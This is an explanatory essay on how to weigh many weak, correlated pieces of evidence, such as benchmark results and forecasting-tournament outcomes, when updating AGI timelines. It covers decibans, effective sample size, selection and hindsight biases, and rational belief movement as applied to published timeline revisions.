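Enough weak observations can shift a forecast as much as one decisive result. Seventeen independent observations that each favor a hypothesis by only 1.2 to 1 together favor it by 22 to 1. But results in AI are seldom independent, and people often decide which ones to count and how much weight to give them after seeing them.

### Measuring evidence in decibans

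Multiplying a long list of likelihood ratios is awkward, so statisticians add their logarithms instead. Alan Turing did this in 1941, when he and his assistant I. J. Good were combining many small clues to break the German navy's Enigma cipher. According to Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, Turing called a factor of ten a "ban", after the town of Banbury, where printers produced their worksheets. For everyday use he preferred a tenth of a ban, the deciban:

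weight of evidence in decibans = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

A ratio of 2 is worth 3 decibans, a ratio of 10 is worth 10, and a ratio of 20 is worth 13. An observation with a ratio of 1.2 is worth 0.79 decibans, so it takes 17 of them to exceed 13 decibans.

Good wrote in *Weight of Evidence* that one deciban, a ratio of about 5 to 4, is roughly the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive. The benchmark pass in the opening example was slightly weaker than that. Someone who judged each result by feel could therefore dismiss all 17 and miss that together they are strong evidence.

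However, 17 passes in a row would be unlikely even if short timelines were right. Each pass in that example would then have a 90% chance, so the full run would have only a 17% chance. A miss counts 4 decibans against short timelines. Allowing for misses, each question adds an average of only 0.31 decibans in favor of short timelines if they are right, so the expected total would take about 41 independent questions to reach 13 decibans.

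Even after 41 questions, there would be an 11% chance of seven or more misses, enough for the total to favor long timelines. Turing found that when the total follows a bell curve, its standard deviation is about three times the square root of its average. A total that averages 13 decibans therefore has a standard deviation of about 11. *The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence* (Good, 2003) calls this "perhaps the most terrifying theorem in mathematics" because it shows how easily evidence can favor the wrong hypothesis.

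### Four results with one cause

In the 2022 tournament, for example, domain experts gave the actual results on three benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad gold 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. These ratios equal 3.6, 5.4, 3.4 and 5.7 decibans, which add up to 18.1 decibans, or about 65 to 1. An observer who had trusted both groups equally as forecasters of AI would become 98% confident in the experts.

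That is far too confident, because one fact was behind all four results. Language models improved faster than either group expected.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that both groups were certain that all four results would occur if language models improved quickly and that none would occur otherwise. The experts gave fast progress a 25% chance, and the superforecasters gave it 10%. Each result by itself would favor the experts by 2.5 to 1, and multiplying the four ratios would give 39 to 1. But because the results would all occur together, each group would give all four the same probability as any one of them, so seeing all four would still favor the experts by only 2.5 to 1.

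Good's rule for evidence that is not independent avoids this mistake:

weight of both results = weight of the first + weight of the second, given the first

If knowing the MATH score let forecasters predict the other three results with certainty, those results would add nothing. In practice, someone who learned the MATH score would have raised their forecast for MMLU without becoming sure of it. If the experts would then have given the MMLU result 50% and the superforecasters 35%, its ratio would have fallen from 3.5 to about 1.4. The true figure is unknown because nobody asked the forecasters how the MATH score would change their MMLU forecasts.

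### How many results they are worth

Without such conditional forecasts, a standard formula gives a rough answer. If n measurements are equally precise and every pair of them has the same correlation r, their average is as precise as the average of a smaller number of independent measurements:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Twenty benchmarks with a correlation of r = 0.5 count as about two independent ones (20 / 10.5). Adding more would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1 / r, which is two here. Four results with the same correlation count as 1.6, or 40% of four. Taking 40% of the tournament's 18.1 decibans leaves 7.2, a ratio of about 5 to 1.

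| Correlation | Four results count as | Combined ratio in favor of the experts | Confidence in the experts, from even odds | Twenty results count as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 65 | 98% | 20 |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 11 | 92% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 84% | 1.9 |
| 0.75 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 78% | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.8 | 74% | 1 |

Most of the reduction happens at low correlations. A correlation of 0.25 cuts the ratio from 65 to 11, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 cuts the ratio only from 5.3 to 3.6.

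Shrinking the total in this way is exact only if the results follow bell curves with the same spread and correlations under both hypotheses, and the hypotheses are equally far apart on every question. The tournament doesn't meet these conditions. For example, the gold medal was a yes-or-no event, and the groups differed more on MMLU than on QuALITY. So the 5 to 1 figure is only a rough guide.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that when sources have correlated errors, the upper limits on their combined precision are often remarkably low, and each further source can add much less than the one before.

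Someone who has no idea how correlated the results are can choose a strategy that does best under the worst possible correlation. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2023) shows that, with two hypotheses and two possible actions, one such strategy is to use a single source and ignore the rest. A very cautious observer of the tournament would therefore pick one question in advance and accept its ratio, which would be between 2.2 and 3.7. This is too cautious for anyone who knows something about how AI results are correlated.

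### How closely benchmarks move together

AI benchmarks are highly correlated. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.79 among twelve benchmarks, including four meant to resemble paid professional work or tasks with many steps. At that correlation, results from all twelve would count as about 1.2 independent results.

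But these figures probably overstate the correlation that the formula needs, which is whether a surprisingly high score on one benchmark makes a surprisingly high score on another more likely. The figures measure whether a model that does well on one benchmark also does well on another. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, which pushes the correlations up. Both groups in the tournament expected later models to be better, so that trend didn't surprise either group.

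In Zhu's data, a single factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and 59.6% after adjusting for release dates to remove the trend. The size of the drop is very uncertain, but a strong common factor seems to remain even among models of similar age.

The common factor may also change over time. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compared four benchmarks and found that one factor explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among models released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The first group had only eight models and the second only four, so the fall could easily be chance.

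Forecast errors are a more direct clue. In AI Digest's survey for 2025, the median forecast was too low on some benchmarks and too high on another. If the errors were almost perfectly correlated, they should have been in the same direction. One year with five benchmarks can't establish the correlation, but it suggests that the correlation of 0.7 to 0.8 between scores is too high for this purpose. A range of 0.25 to 0.75 seems reasonable, which puts the tournament's combined ratio between about 4 and 11.

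### Finding evidence that is more independent

A benchmark on a new subject may add less new evidence than its name suggests. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) examined twelve benchmarks meant to measure how well AI understands the physical world. Models' overall standing on them correlated at 0.95 with their standing on general benchmarks, and general capability accounted for about half of the agreement between the physical benchmarks.

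Evidence can also depend on a single source. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, collected 71 published measurements of AI progress and found that 52 came from one METR program. This made the collection about as concentrated as one split equally among 1.85 sources. METR's measurements share tasks, procedures and statistical methods, so a mistake in any of these could affect all 52. Costa doesn't blame METR and attributes the concentration to how few other organizations have kept comparable long-running records.

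Costa recommends combining several kinds of measurement. Field experiments are probably the most useful addition, because they test whether people work better with AI. Their results can contradict benchmark trends, as in METR's trial, where AI tools slowed programmers down while coding scores were rising. Companies' revenue also adds information that test scores lack, since it surprised nearly everyone in the 2025 survey even though the benchmark forecasts were about right.

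None of these is fully independent of benchmarks, since better models tend to earn more and help workers more. Measurements of research inside AI companies are also less independent than they look. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast relied partly on an index of benchmark scores, so a flaw in those benchmarks could affect both kinds of evidence. It would have less effect on staff interviews and records of how much computing power a company used.

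### Choosing which results to count

Adding up evidence can also mislead people who choose the results after seeing them. If two equally good forecasters disagree on 20 questions, ten results might favor each of them by 2 to 1, so that all 20 together favor neither. But someone who remembers only the ten that favor one forecaster will calculate a ratio of 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. Correcting for correlation would not fix this, because the error comes from leaving out the other ten results.

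Histories of AI forecasting can easily produce this effect. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that AI has surprised experts for over a decade. It cites the sudden jump in FrontierMath scores when OpenAI announced o3, as well as forecasters in 2021 who expected the best score on MATH to reach only 12.7% by June 2022, many of whom thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. These were real forecasting failures, but a fair count must also include disappointments such as SWE-bench Verified, where 2025 scores fell short of both the *AI 2027* scenario and the median forecast in AI Digest's survey.

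Attention to benchmarks is selective as well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* suggests that benchmarks may attract attention when the best models do badly on them. Scores on these benchmarks have room to rise dramatically, while a benchmark that models nearly solve on release doesn't and is soon forgotten. People with long timelines can make the opposite selection by collecting simple tasks that AI still gets wrong and dropping each one once AI can do it.

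Which results to use depends on the question being asked. The tournament's four AI results help judge who forecasts AI better, but whether experts forecast better than superforecasters in general should be judged on all 38 resolved questions. Across those, the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate. An observer who chose the broader question beforehand shouldn't switch to the narrower one just because its answer is more striking.

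Counting the same evidence twice is another form of the problem. Good gives the example of a juror who holds the police's suspicion against the accused, then hears the facts that led to it. Those facts should carry no weight the second time. Similarly, someone who has already shortened their timeline because of fast progress should not shorten it again for the same progress after reading how badly the tournament's forecasters did.

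### Judging likelihoods after the fact

Even with a complete list of results, a person still has to judge how likely each one was under the rival view, which is hard to do fairly once the result is known. After an AI system passes a test, someone with a long timeline may sincerely believe they always expected it to, and someone with a short timeline may believe that nobody with a long one could have expected it.

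Small mistakes of this kind grow when many results are combined. Take the 17 passes from earlier, each with a 90% chance under short timelines and a 75% chance under long ones:

- If the observer remembers the long-timeline forecasts correctly as 75%, the passes favor short timelines by 22 to 1.
- If they remember 80%, the ratio is 7 to 1.
- If they remember 70%, it is 72 to 1.
- If they remember 90%, the passes are no evidence at all.

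A five-point mistake on a single question would hardly matter. Good proposed treating each uncertain weight as a bell curve, which would let independent mistakes partly cancel in the total. But hindsight tends to push all of one person's judgments in the same direction, so the mistakes add up along with the evidence.

Written forecasts fix the list of questions and the probabilities, and make it harder to move a threshold after a near miss. Before analyzing his data, Zhu predicted in writing that adjusting for release dates would lower the main factor's share by at least 15 percentage points. It fell by 14.9, and he reported the prediction as a failure. When he counted each model once instead of treating its different settings separately, the share fell by 24.1 points. Without a written plan, he could have presented the second figure as the main result, and readers would not have known he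 had chosen it.

Where one side wrote nothing down, as with the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic, any likelihood ratio is partly a guess made afterwards.

Ordinary written forecasts also don't show how correlated the forecasters thought the results would be. Organizers could ask them directly, with questions such as "If the MATH score exceeds 80%, what is your forecast for MMLU?" The answers would give the conditional probabilities in Good's rule, so no one would need to guess r. Asking about every combination soon becomes laborious, but the superforecasters in the study of conditional trees managed it for four questions.

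### How strong the record from 2022 to 2026 is

The best argument that the record is strong evidence is that forecasters can learn from one year's errors before making the next year's forecast. Four benchmark scores in one year may all be higher than forecast for the same reason, but a forecaster can correct for that the next year. If the new forecast is also too low, the second error is further evidence under Good's rule because the forecaster already knew about the first.

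This seems to have happened in a series of contests that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt followed from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that performance on benchmarks such as MATH landed in "the far right tail" of forecasters' distributions. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' were still too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* instead reports that experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did, so the contests are better evidence that people underestimated AI than that experts predicted it better. Cotra also found her forecasts for 2026 too conservative within months, a mistake she had made before.

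The record also includes different kinds of evidence, such as test scores, revenue and the speed-up at Anthropic. Suppose these favor short timelines by 3 to 1, 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 respectively (the figures are invented). If they were independent, the combined ratio would be 24 to 1. With a correlation of 0.25, it would be about 8 to 1, which would still raise a 50% probability of short timelines to 89%.

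The argument against adding up weak observations is that most of the forecasting record compares experts with superforecasters, or forecasts with results, rather than people with short and long AGI timelines. In the one survey that compared people by when they expected AGI, those with earlier and later dates were about equally accurate on the 2025 benchmarks. That result has a likelihood ratio near 1, so even many such results together would provide almost no evidence for either side.

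These results can also favor short timelines only up to a limit, however many there are. They are strong evidence against long timelines in which AI progress is slow, but no evidence against long timelines in which progress is fast and AGI needs something more. If the fast-progress view makes up a share q of the probability of long timelines, the combined likelihood ratio in favor of short timelines can never exceed 1 / q.

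For example, suppose the ratio of 24 to 1 compares short timelines with the slow-progress view alone. If that view had accounted for 90% of the probability of long timelines, the results would favor short timelines by about 7 to 1. If it had accounted for half, they would favor short timelines by only 1.9 to 1, and 96% of the remaining probability of long timelines would rest on the fast-progress view. A thousand more results like these could not raise the ratio above 2. This may be why people who defend long timelines in 2026 more often argue about what benchmarks measure than predict that scores will stop rising.

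The high correlations between benchmarks reduce the number of independent results, but they could also mean that one general ability underlies all the scores. A rise in scores would then be better evidence of progress towards AGI. Epoch AI calls this possibility "deep" and contrasts it with a "contingent" one, in which developers improve many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

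Epoch AI found a slight sign of the contingent kind. After the general factor, the next pattern in the scores separated Anthropic's Claude models from others, because Claude was unusually good at tasks that involve taking actions and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. One would expect this if abilities improve mainly where a company invests in them. Anthropic's heavy spending on specialized training material would also support this explanation, as would similar spending by its competitors.

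A test of an unusual ability that no company had trained its models for would help decide between the two possibilities. If models that score well elsewhere also did well on this test, that would be some evidence against the view that AI will progress quickly without reaching AGI. Ordinary benchmark results can't provide such evidence. But outsiders don't know what the companies used in training, so they can't be sure which abilities are unusual for a model.

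## How fast forecasters have moved, and how fast they should

Between January 2025 and April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved from 2027 to the end of 2030 and then to about mid-2029. Eli Lifland's moved from 2032 to 2035 and then to about 2033. These changes could be a sensible response to evidence or an overreaction to news. Both men published their reasons, which help us judge between the two, and probability theory limits how much a rational person's beliefs should move on average.

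### What moved the dates

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives both men's median forecasts and their reasons for most of the changes to them. The table adds two later updates. AGI here means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When | Change in AGI median | Reason given | Did the model or definition change? |
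|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Kokotajlo: 2027 to 2028 | An argument that obstacles would remain after AI mastered the benchmarks | New argument |
| July 2025 | Lifland: 2031 to 2033 | Errors in the forecasting model; signs that AI tools slowed programmers down | Model corrected |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo: 2028 to end of 2029 | A conversation with Ryan Greenblatt | None mentioned |
| November 2025 | Kokotajlo: to 2030 | Progress slower than in *AI 2027* | None mentioned |
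| November 2025 | Lifland: 2033 to 2035 | Early results from a new model | New model |
| April 2026 | Both: about 1.5 years sooner | Faster growth in METR's time horizons; better coding agents | New METR task set; Kokotajlo also lowered a requirement |
| August 2026 | Both: slightly sooner | New estimates from coding speed and revenue | New methods; forecasts now assume the fastest feasible progress |

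Several of these changes came from rethinking old evidence. That can be a good reason to change a forecast, but we can learn little from it about whether AI progress had sped up or slowed down. The August 2026 change is especially hard to interpret, because leaving out the possibility of a deliberate slowdown makes a forecast earlier even if nothing else changes.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An Automated Coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also estimated that an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of one year, down from three, because Claude Opus 4.6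 had impressed him.

A simple exponential shows roughly how much the faster trend and the lower target each mattered. A horizon of three working years is 12 doublings above the 1.5-hour record of April 2026, which would take 66 months at the old rate and 48 at the new one. Lowering the target to one working year cuts the 48 months to about 42. About three-quarters of the total reduction comes from the faster trend and a quarter from the lower target. The project's own model allows doublings to speed up, so its dates are earlier.

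Opus 4.6 contributed to both parts, since its measured horizon also supported the faster trend. A model can be more useful in practice than its horizon would lead one to expect, so this isn't necessarily double counting. But a forecaster who makes both adjustments should check that the second is based on evidence the first didn't include.

The AI Futures Project also gave some weight to AI company researchers who kept predicting that AI research would soon be automated. It reasoned that if nobody at these companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be good evidence against one, so the fact that some do must be evidence for one. The reasoning is correct, but the researchers had already been predicting this, so their repeating it justifies only a small further change in the forecast.

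In August 2026 the AI Futures Project found that three methods, based on time horizons, coding speed and revenue, gave similar dates for an Automated Coder. This made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the forecasters acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from a simple version of the coding-speed method before he set his own inputs.

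That simple version uses Kokotajlo's estimates that AI makes coding twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months and puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028. If AI currently makes coding only 1.04 times as fast, roughly his lower bound, the same calculation gives spring 2030. A trustworthy measurement of today's speed-up could therefore justify moving the date by up to two years.

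Other forecasters moved in the opposite direction. By July 2026, the Metaculus date for "weakly general AI" had moved from April 2027 to August 2028. Members of a crowd don't share a single reason for such a change, and different people take part over time. Some of the delay may reflect the passage of time, because if the chance of arrival is the same each year, the median stays the same number of years away and its date keeps moving later. The expert panel's surveys are even harder to compare, because the first covered scenarios for 2030 and the one in spring 2026 covered AGI itself.

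The AI Futures Project last revised its forecasts after METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic. After the revision, at least one of its forecasters had a median AGI date before 2028.

Forecasters sometimes change their timelines without new evidence. In a comment on a forum copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster said they had moved to slightly longer timelines after thinking more carefully, and that their views were not very stable. Intuition also explains part of the gap between Kokotajlo and Lifland. According to a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo feels that progress in coding agents will lead to an Automated Coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland feels it will take longer.

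### How much a rational belief moves

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, describe a test that does not require knowing what evidence a person saw. It uses two quantities:

movement = the sum of (new probability − old probability)² over all changes

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

For a rational person, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. To see why, take a single change from p to q. Movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

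(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

By the conservation rule, q must equal p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero.

Augenblick and Rabin use the example of someone waiting to see whether two fair coins both land heads. The probability starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the probability falls to zero, a movement of 0.25², or 0.0625. If the first coin lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0 or 100%, a total movement of 0.25² + 0.5², or 0.3125. The average of the two totals is 0.1875, which equals the starting uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

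Someone who gives AGI by 2035 a 20% chance has an uncertainty of 0.16, so the total movement of their forecast, measured as the sum of its squared changes, should be 0.16 on average by the time they know the answer. If the forecast swings by five percentage points every month, each swing adds 0.0025 and the total reaches 0.16 in 64 months. A person who is still near 20% after that has moved much more than a rational person would on average. Monthly swings of one point would take 133 years to reach the same total.

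But 0.16 is an average, and a rational person's total movement can far exceed it. Under Augenblick and Rabin's stricter bound, a rational person starting at 20% has at most a 5% chance of a total movement above about 2.18. Someone whose forecast moved five points a month would take 73 years to reach that figure. The bound is conservative, so the true threshold is probably lower.

Very small movements prove even less. Suppose the person lowers their forecast from 20% to zero in 48 equal monthly steps as the deadline approaches. Their total movement is less than 0.001, but they may still be rational. The average movement across possible futures is still 0.16, because in some of them AGI arrives and the forecast jumps to 100%.

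Median dates are harder to test than probabilities because dates have no fixed scale. A five-year change may be large for someone who is sure of the decade but small for someone who is unsure of the century. Augenblick and Rabin show that when a forecast is a mean date, the expected sum of its squared changes equals the expected fall in variance. If we treat Kokotajlo's medians as means, their squared changes from January 2025 to April 2026 add up to about 6 squared years. That much movement would be normal if the standard deviation of his forecast fell from 5 years to about 4.4, which would lower the variance from 25 to about 19. His published medians do not show whether it did.

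The test is more useful for groups. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of the year tended to do the same in the second. Organizers paid them for taking part, not for accuracy, so the result may not apply to people who forecast AI for a living. The expert panel could run the same test on its members once enough of its questions resolve.

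### Weak evidence feels too strong, and strong evidence too weak

Experiments suggest why forecasts might move too much. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) told 500 people that a computer had chosen one of two decks of cards at random. Participants knew how many diamonds and spades each deck contained. They then saw a card from the chosen deck and estimated the chance that it came from each deck. The researchers used these counts to calculate the correct answers and compared participants' estimates with them for 16 strengths of evidence.

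People overreacted when the correct answer was below about 64%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.8, and underreacted when it was higher. They treated the weakest evidence as about twice as strong as it was. According to the curve Augenblick and colleagues fitted to the answers, a likelihood ratio of 1.2 moves a typical person from 50% to 56% instead of the correct 54.5%, and a ratio of 20 moves them to 88% instead of 95%.

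Most near-term AI results fall in the range where people overreact. Someone who overreacted to the same degree to 17 independent benchmark passes, each with a ratio of 1.2, would end up with odds of about 61 to 1 instead of 22 to 1. But this assumes they judge the results one at a time. When participants saw three cards together, they underreacted to the number of cards. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, also report that people don't recognize when two weak signs of a rare event add up to strong evidence. A forecaster could therefore overreact to each week's AI news but underreact to a whole year's news taken together.

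In another part of the card experiment, participants could pay to see cards before guessing. They bought too many weak signals and too few strong ones. Someone who follows every model release but never reads a careful study of AI's effect on research may be making a similar mistake.

Markets, where more money is at stake, show the same pattern. Augenblick and colleagues examined more than five million sports bets and the prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. Beliefs moved too much when the outcome was far away and news carried little information. In the options market, they moved too little or about the right amount in the last two weeks before expiry. AGI may be years away, so forecasting it resembles the first case, although no market price measures beliefs about it well.

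The pattern has exceptions. In *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026), people who neglect several features of a problem can overreact to both weak and strong evidence. The question asked also matters. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2022) found that people underreacted when judging which hypothesis was true but overreacted when forecasting future outcomes from the same information. People may therefore respond too little to a benchmark result when asked whether it supports short timelines, and too much when asked for a new AGI date.

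In all these experiments, people could calculate the likelihoods. With AI results, forecasters must also guess the likelihoods, which can lead to much larger errors than misjudging the evidence from a card.

### If you expect to change your mind later

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in a 2023 essay that people who expect to worry more about AI risk once they see advanced AI up close should worry more now. The same argument applies to forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

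Suppose someone gives AGI by 2035 a 20% chance but thinks there is a 70% chance that by 2028 they will put it at 50% or higher. Their expected 2028 forecast is then at least 35%, so 20% is too low today. Someone who really believes 20% can give at most a 40% chance to their forecast later reaching 50%, and at most a 21% chance to it reaching 95%.

Someone who gives short timelines a 20% chance can wait for decisive evidence of them, but should expect with nearly 80% probability never to get it. If they already expect that evidence to arrive, they can't keep their forecast low just because it hasn't arrived yet. Waiting makes more sense for expensive decisions that more evidence could change. Even then, waiting is risky, because if short timelines are right, the strongest evidence may arrive only about a year before AGI.

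Carlsmith's argument applies only to changes of mind that the person would consider justified. Someone may expect to become more worried because their friends will panic or because an impressive demonstration will frighten them. Neither would be evidence about AGI, so neither is a reason to change the forecast today. The card experiments suggest that people's reactions to weak evidence are often unjustified.

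### Turning a result into a new date

Suppose someone gives equal weight to the two forecasters from earlier who each assume a constant yearly chance of AGI, one with a median of three years and the other with a median of 24. The combined median is 7.2 years. The table shows how far different results should move it, ignoring the time spent waiting for them.

| Result | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the short timeline | Median time to AGI |
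|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 50% | 7.2 years |
| AI passes a benchmark that both sides expected it to pass | 1.2 for short | 55% | 6.5 years |
| AI fails that benchmark | 2.5 for long | 29% | 13.3 years |
| A surprise that the short-timeline side thought four times as likely | 4 for short | 80% | 4.0 years |

A pass brings the date forward by about nine months, while a failure delays it by six years. Moving the date by several years after every expected success is therefore an overreaction, and treating a failure as a minor delay is probably an underreaction. Moving this person's median forward by 18 months, about as far as Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs in April 2026, would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. The forecasts have different shapes, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that such a move doesn't require dramatic evidence.

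A forecaster's median can also move in a predictable direction without any mistake. In the original benchmark example, where the person gives a pass an 82.5% chance, their median after the result will on average be five months later than it is now. The conservation rule applies to their probability of short timelines, which still averages 50%. Lifland's AGI median moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. That looks like repeatedly reacting too slowly, but medians alone can't establish it. A better record would give the probability of AGI by a few fixed dates, such as 2030, 2035 and 2050, each time the forecast changes.

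Forecasters who write down likelihoods in advance should say how likely each outcome is under each view. Redwood Research did part of this when it examined Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood expected it to be clear by mid-2027 that the forecast was wrong. But it also expected that by early 2027 AI might make research engineering at the leading companies about twice as fast, and would usually complete tasks that take a skilled engineer a working day. Because Redwood expected this progress even though it doubted the forecast, these achievements would not, by themselves, show that Anthropic was right.

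Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. A 50% horizon that long should therefore hardly change the author's timeline, while one of only a few weeks should change it more.

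Results close to expectations justify little change in forecasts. Epoch AI's review of the 2025 survey concluded that forecasters as a whole shouldn't update much on the benchmarks where their forecasts were too high, although individuals with more extreme forecasts might need to.

When forecasters change their model and add new data at the same time, they can also run the old model on the new data and publish both dates. Readers could then see how much of the change in the forecast came from the new data and how much from the new model.
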